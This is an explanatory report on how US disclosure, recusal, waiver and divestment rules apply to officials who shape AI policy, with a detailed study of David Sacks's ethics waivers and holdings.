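Members of Congress may own AI shares and vote on AI laws, provided they report what they own and trade. No law or House or Senate rule requires them to sell anything when they take office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026). The Senate Ethics Manual also allows senators to vote on issues that generally affect their own finances, because the Senate relies on public disclosure to monitor and deter conflicts. The drafters of its original code called disclosure "the heart of the code of conduct".

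A senator who knows that reporters will see her trades may decide not to buy a chipmaker's shares before a vote on chip exports. If she buys them anyway, voters can hold it against her and a rival can campaign on it. Her colleagues can take the shares into account when she argues against export limits.

Disclosure does not remove the financial stake, however. An official who reports $500,000 of Nvidia stock gains as much from a favourable export decision as one who hides the same holding, so any benefit of disclosure has to come from how people react to it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, grant that disclosure would probably work if everyone were rational and well informed. They add that when health and safety disclosure rules have helped, it was usually because those who had to disclose changed their behaviour, not because readers did.

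### Who files and who checks

Representatives file their disclosure reports with the Clerk of the House and senators file theirs with the Secretary of the Senate, and anyone can read the reports online. In each chamber, an ethics committee of members oversees the filings. In the executive branch, agency ethics officials review most public reports, and the Office of Government Ethics also reviews those of the president and Senate-confirmed appointees. Reviewers look for missing information and conflicts of interest but generally assume the entries are accurate.

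Many less senior staff and part-time advisers file confidential reports, which only ethics officials see. Confidentiality makes it easier to recruit experts who value their privacy, and an ethics official can still tell an adviser to stay out of a decision. But reporters, voters and political opponents cannot respond to conflicts disclosed only in these reports. An official who reviews chip export licences may have more influence over an AI company than most House members do, while the public knows much less about what that official owns.

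The STOCK Act would originally have put the trades of about 28,000 executive branch employees online, in a searchable database that also covered Congress. In 2013, after concerns about the safety of security officials and diplomats, Congress cut the number of executive branch employees covered to about 70, according to Public Citizen's *The Impact of the STOCK Act on Stock Trading Activity*. Congress also ended online reporting of congressional aides' trades and dropped the plan for a database. Johnson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica spent more than a year gathering nearly 3,200 records on Trump appointees before they could publish a searchable collection.

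### Late reports and the $200 fee

Under the U.S. Code, the $200 fee for a late report applies only when the report is more than 30 days late, so a member who reports a trade after 74 days owes nothing. Hutton, Shu and Song write in *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* (2025) that ethics committees often waive the fee, but nobody outside the committees can say how frequently. James Copland of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing in November 2025 that no public record shows whether any official has ever paid it. He also said that prosecutors had never charged a member of Congress under the STOCK Act (Committee on House Administration, *Taking Stock of the STOCK Act*, hearing transcript, 2026). He did not conclude from this that members had done nothing wrong, since insider trading is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

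Hutton and colleagues found that members reported about 13% of their trades late between 2013 and 2023. The rate was 15.9% for reports filed in the run-up to an election (from a month before the member's primary to the general election) and 11.5% at other times. Members seeking re-election also reported less profitable trades during the run-up, with returns about 0.27 percentage points lower over 45 days. Retiring members showed no such pattern.

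Representative Mike Garcia, a California Republican, sold Boeing shares weeks before his committee published a harsh report on the company's fatal crashes. He disclosed the sale after the legal deadline and after winning the 2020 election by 333 votes. Members apparently fear publicity, as the case for disclosure assumes, but some respond by reporting late instead of avoiding the trade. However, the average difference in profit is small, about $40 on a $15,000 trade, which hardly suggests that the trades relied on valuable secrets.

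Some members also file reports that are hard to read. Dong, Xu and Yu (2026), in *Unreadable Political Trades*, compared handwritten, scanned reports with typed electronic ones from 2014 to 2022. The trades in the handwritten reports were more profitable, more often went through a spouse or child, and reached the public later. Hutton and colleagues also found higher profits on trades reported on paper, but the difference was clear only from 2016 onward.

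Even a report filed on time can come too late to affect a decision. If a senator buys a chipmaker's shares on 1 March and votes on chip exports two weeks later, the law may allow her until 15 April to report the purchase, a month after the vote.

Other reports do arrive in time. The president bought up to $1 million of Warner Bros. Discovery bonds on 19 September 2025, while Paramount was seeking to buy the company. At the November hearing, Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, pointed out that the president had a personal stake in a merger his administration could influence.

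### Trading before and after the STOCK Act

Senators traded much less after the STOCK Act. Public Citizen found that the reported value of their trades was 66% lower in the three years after the Act than in the three years before. The number of trades fell by 68% from 2009 to 2015. But trading had spiked before the Act, reaching 7,582 transactions in 2010, according to the Cato Institute, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. A few senators also make most of the trades, so the total would drop if one or two of them retired.

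Some studies find that unusual profits disappeared too. Karadas (2019), in *Trading on Private Information*, found that from 2004 to 2010 the stocks powerful Republicans bought beat the ones they sold by more than 35% a year, measured over one-week holding periods. That advantage disappeared after the STOCK Act. Krishna's *Senators' Abnormal Gains Vanish After STOCK Act* describes a study which found that senators' gains of up to 8.8% a year ended after the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an exposé in 2011.

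The exposé came before the law, so bad publicity may have mattered as much as faster reporting. Publicity also fades. *Profiting from connections*, a study of whether brokerage houses give politicians stock tips, found that politicians' extra profits on trades connected to the brokerages disappeared around the time Congress passed the Act, when scrutiny was intense, and later returned.

It is also unclear how large an advantage members had before the Act. Eggers and Hainmueller found that members in general trailed the market from 2004 to 2008, while Wei and Zhou found large gains among party leaders and argued that the Act had not ended them. The Act also confirmed that insider-trading law covers members at the same time as it sped up disclosure, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

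Disclosure can even increase an official's profit. A company's shares tend to rise when a senator's purchase becomes public, which makes the senator's own shares worth more. Investors apparently see the purchase as a sign that the company will get favourable treatment. *Stock purchases by senators generate abnormal returns for firms* (Abdurakhmonov et al., 2022) found that a company's lobbying and campaign donations can amplify the gain when the senator has jurisdiction over the company.

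Evidence on how disclosure affects decisions is less direct. House members had to report their holdings every year when they voted on the 2008 bank bailout, yet those with shares in financial firms supported it more often than others. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration declared their ties to drug companies, and those with ties still voted somewhat differently from those without. Disclosure may have reduced these differences, but it did not eliminate them.

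### Experiments on biased advice

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which some participants advised others on how much money a jar of coins held. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, the 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students, randomly assigned to advise or estimate. Advisers examined each of six jars closely, while estimators saw each one for about ten seconds from three feet away.

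Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, their advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator saw a note disclosing this in large type under the advice.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
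| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between their suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone they had warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up, tested both explanations. Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed, since some advisers toned down their advice to remain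 believable.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. The average guess after disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly right. Estimators still earned less because their individual guesses varied widely, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

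A second experiment avoided this problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, kept the same adviser throughout, and received handwritten disclosures. They discounted conflicted advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but they still earned less than when they didn't know about it.

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference.

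Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe six experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to comply. In one version, participants chose between two dice rolls, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would win a prize only if the participant picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants complied if they did not know about the prize, and 81% complied if the adviser had told them about it.

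One reason is that refusing can look like an accusation of dishonesty, as *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four further experiments. The pressure to follow the advice was much weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, and it also fell when people could decide in private. An agency head might therefore find it easier to reject a recommendation from an adviser on AI if an ethics office's memo disclosed the adviser's shares than if the adviser disclosed them in person.

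A financial tie can also look like a qualification. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that disclosing a conflict could make readers trust a blogger's expertise more, unless they stopped to think about the disclosure. A legislator who knows little about AI could easily take "investor in several AI companies" as a sign of expertise too.

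### When disclosure leads people to avoid conflicts

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) report in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict. Their advisers saw a large grid and knew how many of its dots were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner and had to estimate the total. When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure backfired again, with advisers exaggerating by about 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

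In the next experiment, advisers could choose between pay for an accurate estimate and a larger payment for an estimate that was far too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict. When they knew that the person they were advising would find out, 33% did. People who received advice under the disclosure rule earned $1.73 on average, compared with $0.71 without it. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was required, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose.

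Most of those who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it. An official about to take a job in AI policy can often make a similar choice by selling listed shares first. That choice is much harder for a start-up founder whose shares nobody can buy yet, or for an AI company's employee who would have to give up a salary. Disclosure is therefore likely to reduce the harm from a senator's Nvidia shares more than the harm from an adviser's job at an AI company.

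### Whether laboratory advice resembles public office

Participants in these experiments were strangers who met once or a few times, for a few dollars. Officials have careers to protect, and journalists and opponents read their filings. During the 2022 campaign, Republicans called Representative Tom Malinowski, a New Jersey Democrat, "Trader Tom" and accused him of breaking the disclosure law more than 140 times. Senator Kelly Loeffler, a Georgia Republican, spent months of her 2020 campaign answering accusations of insider trading and lost her seat, although the Justice Department had cleared her. Many things decide an election, but other members of Congress have surely noticed both cases.

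Experiments that add some of these pressures have had mixed results. Loewenstein and colleagues cite one study in which disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers, and another in which many rounds of feedback taught people how to respond. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

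Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments with encouraging results are the unrealistic ones, because they make it far too obvious that the adviser is lying. That concern applies strongly to AI policy. If an adviser who owns AI shares says that a new model poses little risk, nobody may be able to check the claim for years, and the adviser may sincerely believe it.

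In the 2011 follow-up, people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. The unconflicted advice seemed to help only if people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Members of Congress can at least hear both sides in debates, while an adviser in a private White House meeting may face no opposition.

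The experiments therefore apply better to advisers than to elected officials. A legislator mostly discloses to the public, which can react over months, whereas an adviser needs to persuade only a few people, who may have to decide the same day. Many of the advisers for whom the laboratory results are most worrying file confidentially, so outsiders cannot scrutinize their disclosures.

### Evidence from other countries

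Countries where the public can see politicians' disclosures tend to have better governments. In *Disclosure by Politicians*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2010) collected the disclosure rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. The law required some disclosure in 109 of them, but the researchers could obtain completed forms in only 55, a few of which had voluntary systems.

In a cross-country comparison adjusted for income and democratic history, countries with publicly available disclosure forms scored 0.31 points higher on a corruption index from 0 to 6, where a higher score means less corruption. That result is only weakly significant. In the same comparison, countries that required disclosure, whether or not the public could see it, scored 0.47 points lower than countries that did not.

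Corruption probably leads countries to pass disclosure laws, rather than the laws causing corruption. That would also explain why countries with stronger bodies for checking the forms scored worse. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence that public disclosure reduces corruption, because honest governments may be more willing to publish. Djankov and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish cause.

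They also found that publishing the sources of politicians' wealth, such as the names of companies, was more consistently associated with good government than publishing amounts. For AI policy, knowing that an official owns part of a particular AI developer is probably more useful than knowing that the official has $2 million in unnamed investments.

Britain and the United States both scored highly for making legislators identify their interests. British MPs must list in a public register any shareholding worth more than £70,000 or more than 15% of a company, and a smaller one if others might reasonably think it influences them. They normally have 28 days to report a change. The register does not list every trade, so it is less useful than US filings for spotting suspicious timing. But MPs must also declare a relevant interest when they speak in a debate, so colleagues know about it when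 they hear the argument. US senators do not have to do this, so one who owns Nvidia shares can argue against chip controls without mentioning them.

Penalties can be heavier in Britain as well. Djankov and colleagues mention two Labour MPs, Mo Mowlam and Bob Wareing, who failed to declare outside interests and gave wrong information when challenged. Mowlam received a mild censure, but the House of Commons suspended Wareing.

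### What the filings miss about AI

US filings reveal conflicts most clearly when officials own shares in well-known companies, because any reader can see why Nvidia stock matters to someone who sets chip policy. A stake in a private start-up that builds AI agents might appear under an unfamiliar name with the description "software", and a stake in a company that rents out data centres might appear as "real estate". Both descriptions would be accurate, but a reporter searching the filings for "AI" would find neither. Some officials withhold names altogether, including at least a dozen Trump appointees who declined to identify former clients, according to Johnson and colleagues.

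Private stakes can also become much more valuable without any trade to report. Suppose an official's shares in an AI start-up are worth $200,000 in December, and a funding round in March raises their value to $2 million. The official has not traded, so no transaction report is due, and the new value may not appear until the annual report in May of the following year. During those 14 months, the official could help write rules that determine whether the start-up survives.

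Disclosure reveals less about investments held through funds. Under the U.S. Code, filers do not have to list what a widely held fund owns if they have no control over its investments and the fund is publicly traded or diversified. This makes sense for an index fund, because anyone can look up its holdings. But a diversified venture fund may also qualify, and the public often has no way to find out which AI start-ups it owns.

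Disclosure only partly reveals officials' future jobs. An official who has already accepted a post at an AI company must list it in the annual report, but one who is still negotiating tells only the ethics office, and the public may not find out until the official leaves.

Congress could easily close some of these gaps by requiring filers to mark every company that develops AI or supplies AI developers, and to list the AI companies in any private fund they own. But an official who only hopes for a job at an AI company next year would still have nothing to report.

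## Recusal and waivers

Disclosure alone does not stop officials from making decisions that affect their own investments. Section 208, a US criminal statute from 1962, bars executive branch officials from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests. An official with such an interest can sell it, stay out of the decision (recusal) or get written permission to take part (an ethics waiver).

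Officials can break this law just by taking part in a matter in which they have a financial interest, even if they take no bribe and make a sound decision. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the breach was wilful. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from a group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year. The low number could mean that officials follow the rule or that prosecutors seldom look for breaches.

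### Which officials the law covers

According to the U.S. Code, Section 208 applies to officers and employees of the executive branch and independent agencies, directors and staff of Federal Reserve banks, and officials of the District of Columbia. It also applies to special government employees, temporary officials who work under lighter ethics rules. The section applies equally to an unpaid adviser who spends two days a week on AI policy at the White House and a full-time official who licenses chip exports.

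The federal recusal law does not cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress, because the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) exclude them. It also does not cover congressional aides, because they work for the legislative branch.

The usual argument for exempting the president from recusal is that only the president can sign bills and command the armed forces, so recusal would leave some decisions with no one to make them. The same reasoning applies to the vice president, who has to be ready to take over those duties at any time. If members of Congress had to sit out votes that affected their investments, their constituents would lose their representation on those votes, and a large tax bill might disqualify almost everyone. Another argument for these exemptions is that voters can remove elected officials.

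These are decent arguments against forcing elected officials to recuse themselves, but they do not justify letting officials keep their shares. A president who has sold his Nvidia stock can decide on chip exports without that conflict. The exemption also had the odd result that Trump could clear Nvidia to sell chips to China while his accounts held its shares, whereas a Commerce Department official with $100,000 of Nvidia stock might have risked prosecution for approving the same sales.

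### Whose interests count

Section 208 covers an official's own investments and treats the interests of a spouse, minor child or general partner as the official's own. It does the same for the interests of any organisation where the official is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. The section applies only if the official knows about the interest.

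Section 208 treats an adviser who still works for an AI laboratory like someone who owns it, even if the adviser holds no shares. An official who is negotiating a job with an AI company must also stay out of decisions that affect the company, a conflict that public disclosure often misses. The section does not cover the financial interests of adult children, so an official could legally take part in a decision that enriched an adult daughter's AI start-up, though other ethics rules on impartiality might apply.

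### Taking part personally and substantially

The law covers officials who take part "personally and substantially", which includes giving advice or a recommendation, so an adviser who never signs anything can still break it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials take part personally if they act themselves or actively supervise a subordinate who does, and substantially if their involvement matters to the outcome. Formal responsibility for an office is not enough, so the head of an export bureau who never hears about a routine chip licence has not taken part in it. The head would be taking part if they told a subordinate to loosen the licence's conditions.

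### Particular matters and broad policy

Section 208 covers only a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable group of them. In the regulation's examples, a rule limiting prescription drug prices is a particular matter because it focuses on drug companies, while a proposal for broad health care reform is not, because it affects everyone in the country.

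A government contract with one AI laboratory is clearly a particular matter involving a specific party. A safety rule for everyone who develops large AI models is also a particular matter, but one of "general applicability", because it affects a group without naming anyone in it. A national AI strategy that covers schools, research, jobs and defence is probably too broad to count, so an official could help write it while owning $10 million of AI shares. A single chapter of the strategy might still count if, for example, it required the Pentagon to buy drones from a handful of American manufacturers.

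This boundary becomes less useful as AI spreads. A rule on AI in 2015 would have affected fairly few companies, but a similar rule today might affect banks, hospitals and most software companies. The more of the economy a policy reaches, the easier it is to argue that Section 208 doesn't apply, even if a few AI companies stand to gain far more than anyone else.

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the official's interest. This requires a close causal link and a real possibility of a gain or loss of any size. A decision to let Nvidia sell chips in China directly affects an official who owns Nvidia shares. It might also help an electricity company, if Nvidia's profits paid for new designs that led to more American data centres, but that causal chain is too long and uncertain to count.

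### Exemptions for small holdings and funds

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) exempts some interests that it considers too small or remote to require recusal. An official may take part in a matter while owning up to $15,000 of shares in a listed company that is a party to it, such as a contractor. OGE's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised that limit from $5,000. The limit is $25,000 for a listed company that the matter affects but that is not a party. For a rule of general applicability, it is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. The holdings of a spouse and minor children count towards these limits.

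Suppose an official owns $20,000 of shares in a listed AI developer and has no other AI investments:

| Matter | Exempt up to | May the official take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with that developer | $15,000 | No |
| Contract with a competitor, which would cost the developer sales | $25,000 | Yes |
| Safety rule for all developers of large models | $25,000 in one company, $50,000 in all | Yes |
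| Broad national AI strategy | No limit, because it is not a particular matter | Yes |

If the holding were worth $200,000, the official would have to stay out of everything except the strategy.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* also cover diversified mutual funds of any value and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on one sector, such as semiconductors. An official with $500,000 in an index fund that is 8% Nvidia can therefore decide on Nvidia's export licence, but one who owns $40,000 of Nvidia stock directly cannot. The distinction is defensible because an index fund creates a much milder conflict.

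The exemption for small shareholdings applies only to listed shares, and the fund exemptions apply only to registered funds. A $500 stake in a private AI start-up can disqualify an official from working on a contract with that start-up, and a venture capital fund gets no exemption for being diversified. These limits make sense because a small stake in a start-up can quickly become valuable. They also mean that a venture investor who joins the government will usually need to sell many investments, recuse often or get a waiver.

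### How officials get a waiver

To get an ordinary waiver, an official must describe the matter and fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for their appointment. Before the official takes part, that person may decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's work. Advisory committee members can also get a waiver under a different test that weighs the need for their services against the potential conflict.

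The factors the regulation lists for an ordinary waiver include the size of the interest, in dollars and relative to the official's wealth, and the official's discretion over the matter. A stake of $5 million is half of a $10 million fortune but only 0.25% of a $2 billion one. A very rich official can therefore argue for a waiver on a stake that would clearly disqualify a colleague. This is partly reasonable, because a billionaire has less reason to care about $5 million. But if wealth gets too much weight, the officials with the largest stakes will find it easiest to keep them.

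The president has delegated to the White House counsel the power to grant waivers for White House staff. Whoever grants a waiver should consult the Office of Government Ethics first where practicable. The government must release a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks, although it may withhold some details.

### David Sacks's two jobs

David Sacks agreed to advise Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as long as he could keep working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House made him an unpaid special government employee.

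Special government employees should work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. According to a letter from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2025), any day with government pay or more than trivial work counts towards the limit. Her office also writes that private companies may pay these employees for time spent on government work, which the law forbids for regular staff. In another letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren refers to a 50/50 split between Sacks's two jobs. A year has about 260 weekdays, so an even split would use all 130 days.

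In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress questioned whether Sacks had already exceeded the limit, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). To do so, he would have needed to work nearly four days a week for the roughly 34 weeks since the inauguration. That is possible for an adviser covering two industries, but nobody could confirm it without a record of his working days.

His first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Under the usual definitions, that would include a law that applies to every company issuing a certain kind of cryptocurrency, but not an enforcement case against one of them.

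The White House said that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments. Dolor (2025), in *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments*, reported that the sales took place before Sacks started the job. About $85 million of the total was his own, according to Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. In a Senate Banking Committee letter, Warren told Sacks that the timing remained unclear. She wrote that it mattered because Trump had announced a plan involving five cryptocurrencies that were also the largest holdings of a fund in which Craft had invested. Craft said it had left that fund in January.

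The second waiver covered AI. Loizos dates it to June 2025, but The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both waivers to March. The White House posted the AI memo online on 13 June. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies such as Meta and xAI. He was also selling Amazon shares and interests in about 90 venture funds.

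### How many AI investments he kept

The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft, and classed 449 of them as AI-related. The AI waiver listed only 11 of these under "A.I. Interests". It listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services. Palantir, for instance, was listed as "software as a service", while its website offered AI-powered automation. Forty-one of the companies had AI in their names.

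The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as an AI company:

| Definition | Investments | Share of all 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI in the waiver | 11 | 1.6% |
| Labelled as AI, or AI in the company's name | Up to 52 | 7.3% |
| Promotes AI products or services | 449 | 63.4% |

The narrow count is too low to fairly describe a portfolio that included Resemble.AI and CrewAI. According to the waiver, many of the software companies did not materially use AI in their core business at the time but were likely to later. That likely future use is a reason to count them, because an adviser who shapes AI policy for years can affect their future value.

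The broad count probably includes some companies with little to gain from AI policy. A payroll software company might well have advertised an AI assistant by late 2025, but looser limits on chip exports would hardly change its value. The count also doesn't measure how much money is involved, and one large stake could matter more than 400 small ones. Sacks's public filings left out the amounts.

The labels also affect the White House's main defence, which is that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. If the calculation left out companies labelled as software, he could have kept all 438 of them without lowering that percentage. The figure would be more useful if the White House had listed the companies it counted and the value of each stake.

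### What he worked on while holding them

The strongest example from Sacks's time in office involves the GENIUS Act, which he promoted. This 2025 law covers stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers, and the stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo welcomed the law and filed for a stock market listing two months after it passed. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile, lists BitGo as an investment that Craft exited in 2026.

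Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained "no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but Section 208 also covers rules that affect a whole industry. A law that made stablecoin services 10% more valuable would have added about $13 million to Craft's stake without mentioning BitGo, and the waiver allowed this kind of conflict.

The accusation about chip exports is weaker. Sacks helped remove limits on sales by Nvidia and other chipmakers, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials worried that China would get access to the chips. The New York Times argued that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help Sacks's investments. Hoffman replied that none of his holdings benefited from the deal. The link between chip exports and most software start-ups is probably too indirect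 to meet the legal test.

Sacks also supported the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted a single federal law, called a "50-state patchwork" a "startup killer". If he was right, removing the state laws would help AI start-ups, including those in Craft's portfolio. Supporters who argue that the order would save start-ups therefore cannot easily deny that it would benefit their investors.

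Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, an AI chat start-up he co-founded. Hoffman said this was allowed, but Section 208 treats a company's financial interests as its director's own, so Sacks would have needed to recuse himself from matters that affected Glue unless a waiver covered them.

### What critics and defenders say

Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, who called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. She told NPR (2025) that such a waiver was "like a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison accurately describes the effect, since someone with a valid waiver does not break Section 208 by taking part in the matters it covers. But a pardon forgives a crime, whereas Congress wrote waivers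 into the law from the start. Clark's stronger point is that the White House did not properly show that the remaining interests were too small to matter.

Warren made a related complaint in her letter to OGE, that the public could not check the facts in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public. She also asked what part OGE had played in granting the waiver.

Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is a good answer to the claim that he took the job to get rich, but a weaker one to the claim of bias, because what he stood to gain from a decision in July depended on the investments he kept, not the money he gave up in March.

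He also said in his defence that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Hoffman said the office had decided which types of AI company he should sell. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting assets or received a waiver. OGE's involvement is evidence in his favour, but Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver, as Jacobin's *Trump's Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* (2025) noted. The firing may have made the office reluctant to oppose the White House.

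Sacks might have given the same advice with no investments, since he may have invested in AI and crypto because he believed in them. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed Sacks on AI, told NPR that he objected more to Sacks's judgment than to his conflicts of interest.

### After the White House job

Sacks left the post in March 2026. Reuters reported that he said on Bloomberg Television on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. The Daily Signal confirmed his departure with an administration official and reported that he had not served the 130 days consecutively. If he worked exactly 130 days in the 14 months after the inauguration, he averaged about two days a week, though he could legally have worked somewhat more because the limit applies to each 365-day period.

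Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose first members Trump had appointed the day before, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). He said the new role would let him make recommendations on more than AI.

Sacks remained influential. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks passed on industry concerns, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day involvement, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

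Section 208 would apply to the May intervention if he was acting as a special government employee on the council, but not if he was acting as a private citizen, who can phone the president about a draft order without recusing himself. An informal adviser can have as much influence as an official without being subject to the conflict rules.

### Recusal or a waiver for an AI adviser

Recusal works well for officials with one or two conflicts. Someone with $200,000 of shares in a chip designer can leave chip exports to a colleague and still work on AI in schools or the testing of new models. An adviser with stakes in hundreds of AI companies would have to stay out of almost every rule for the industry and would have little left to do. A waiver for the whole industry would let that adviser work on those rules, but it would also remove the protection that Section 208 provides.

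In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) argues that expertise is well worth some conflict of interest. She recalls Senator Orrin Hatch asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money, and asks whether readers would rather have someone like Hatch or an experienced AI investor shaping policy. She also doubts that Sacks, who has an estimated $2 billion, would go to Washington to enrich himself. Sacks told her that people from universities and think tanks often lack a feel for how the technology industry works.

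The government needs expertise, but an investor who sells his shares keeps the knowledge he gained from owning them. If officials had to sell, the government would lose only the experts who refuse to or cannot, such as founders whose shares have no buyers yet. Great wealth does not rule out bias either, since people can favour their own interests without noticing. Shontell herself wants "radical transparency" and no major conflicts among people close to the president.

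A narrower waiver could keep most of an adviser's expertise at less risk. For example, the White House could have let Sacks advise on research funding and general AI rules but kept him out of contracts and of policy on stablecoins, where Craft had a large stake. It could have capped the value of each stake the waiver covered and made the waiver expire after six months, giving him time to sell more. It could also have published what he sold and when, which the available filings omit.

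Narrow waivers are harder to follow. A meeting about chip exports may turn into a discussion of Nvidia, and an ethics lawyer is unlikely to be in the room. Still, a narrow waiver would have given Sacks and his critics a clearer limit than permission to work on a whole industry.

Who grants a waiver may matter as much as its terms. The White House counsel works for the president, who usually wants the adviser in the job. An independent ethics office would be stricter, perhaps too strict, because people would blame it for a scandal but not for an unfilled post. Its independence would also be limited as long as the president could fire its director.

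A reasonable compromise would require OGE to publish a written opinion on every waiver for a senior official before the waiver takes effect. The president could still overrule the office, but would have to do so openly. If OGE approved Sacks's waivers, as he says, a published opinion would have been his best defence.

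## Divestment and bans on owning or trading shares

Officials who sell a conflicting investment no longer need a waiver or have to stay out of decisions about it. Ethics rules often require executive branch officials to sell, but members of Congress can keep whatever they own. In July 2026 the House passed a bill to restrict members' trading, but it would not have required anyone to sell.

### What different bans do

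Politicians use "stock trading ban" to mean several different rules. Some mainly stop officials from profiting from what they learn in office, while others also remove the financial stake that could bias their decisions.

| Rule | Informational advantage | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sell assets that conflict with the job | Ends it for those companies only | Removes the stake in those companies |
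| Own no individual shares | Ends it for individual shares | Removes the stake, except through funds |
| Make no new purchases | Ends it for purchases, not sales | Leaves existing stakes in place |
| Give notice before selling | Makes quick sales harder | No effect |

Suppose a senator takes office with $500,000 of Nvidia shares. If she votes for looser chip export limits and the share price rises 10%, she gains $50,000. A law that only bans buying shares would not prevent this, because she could keep the ones she already owns for her whole career.

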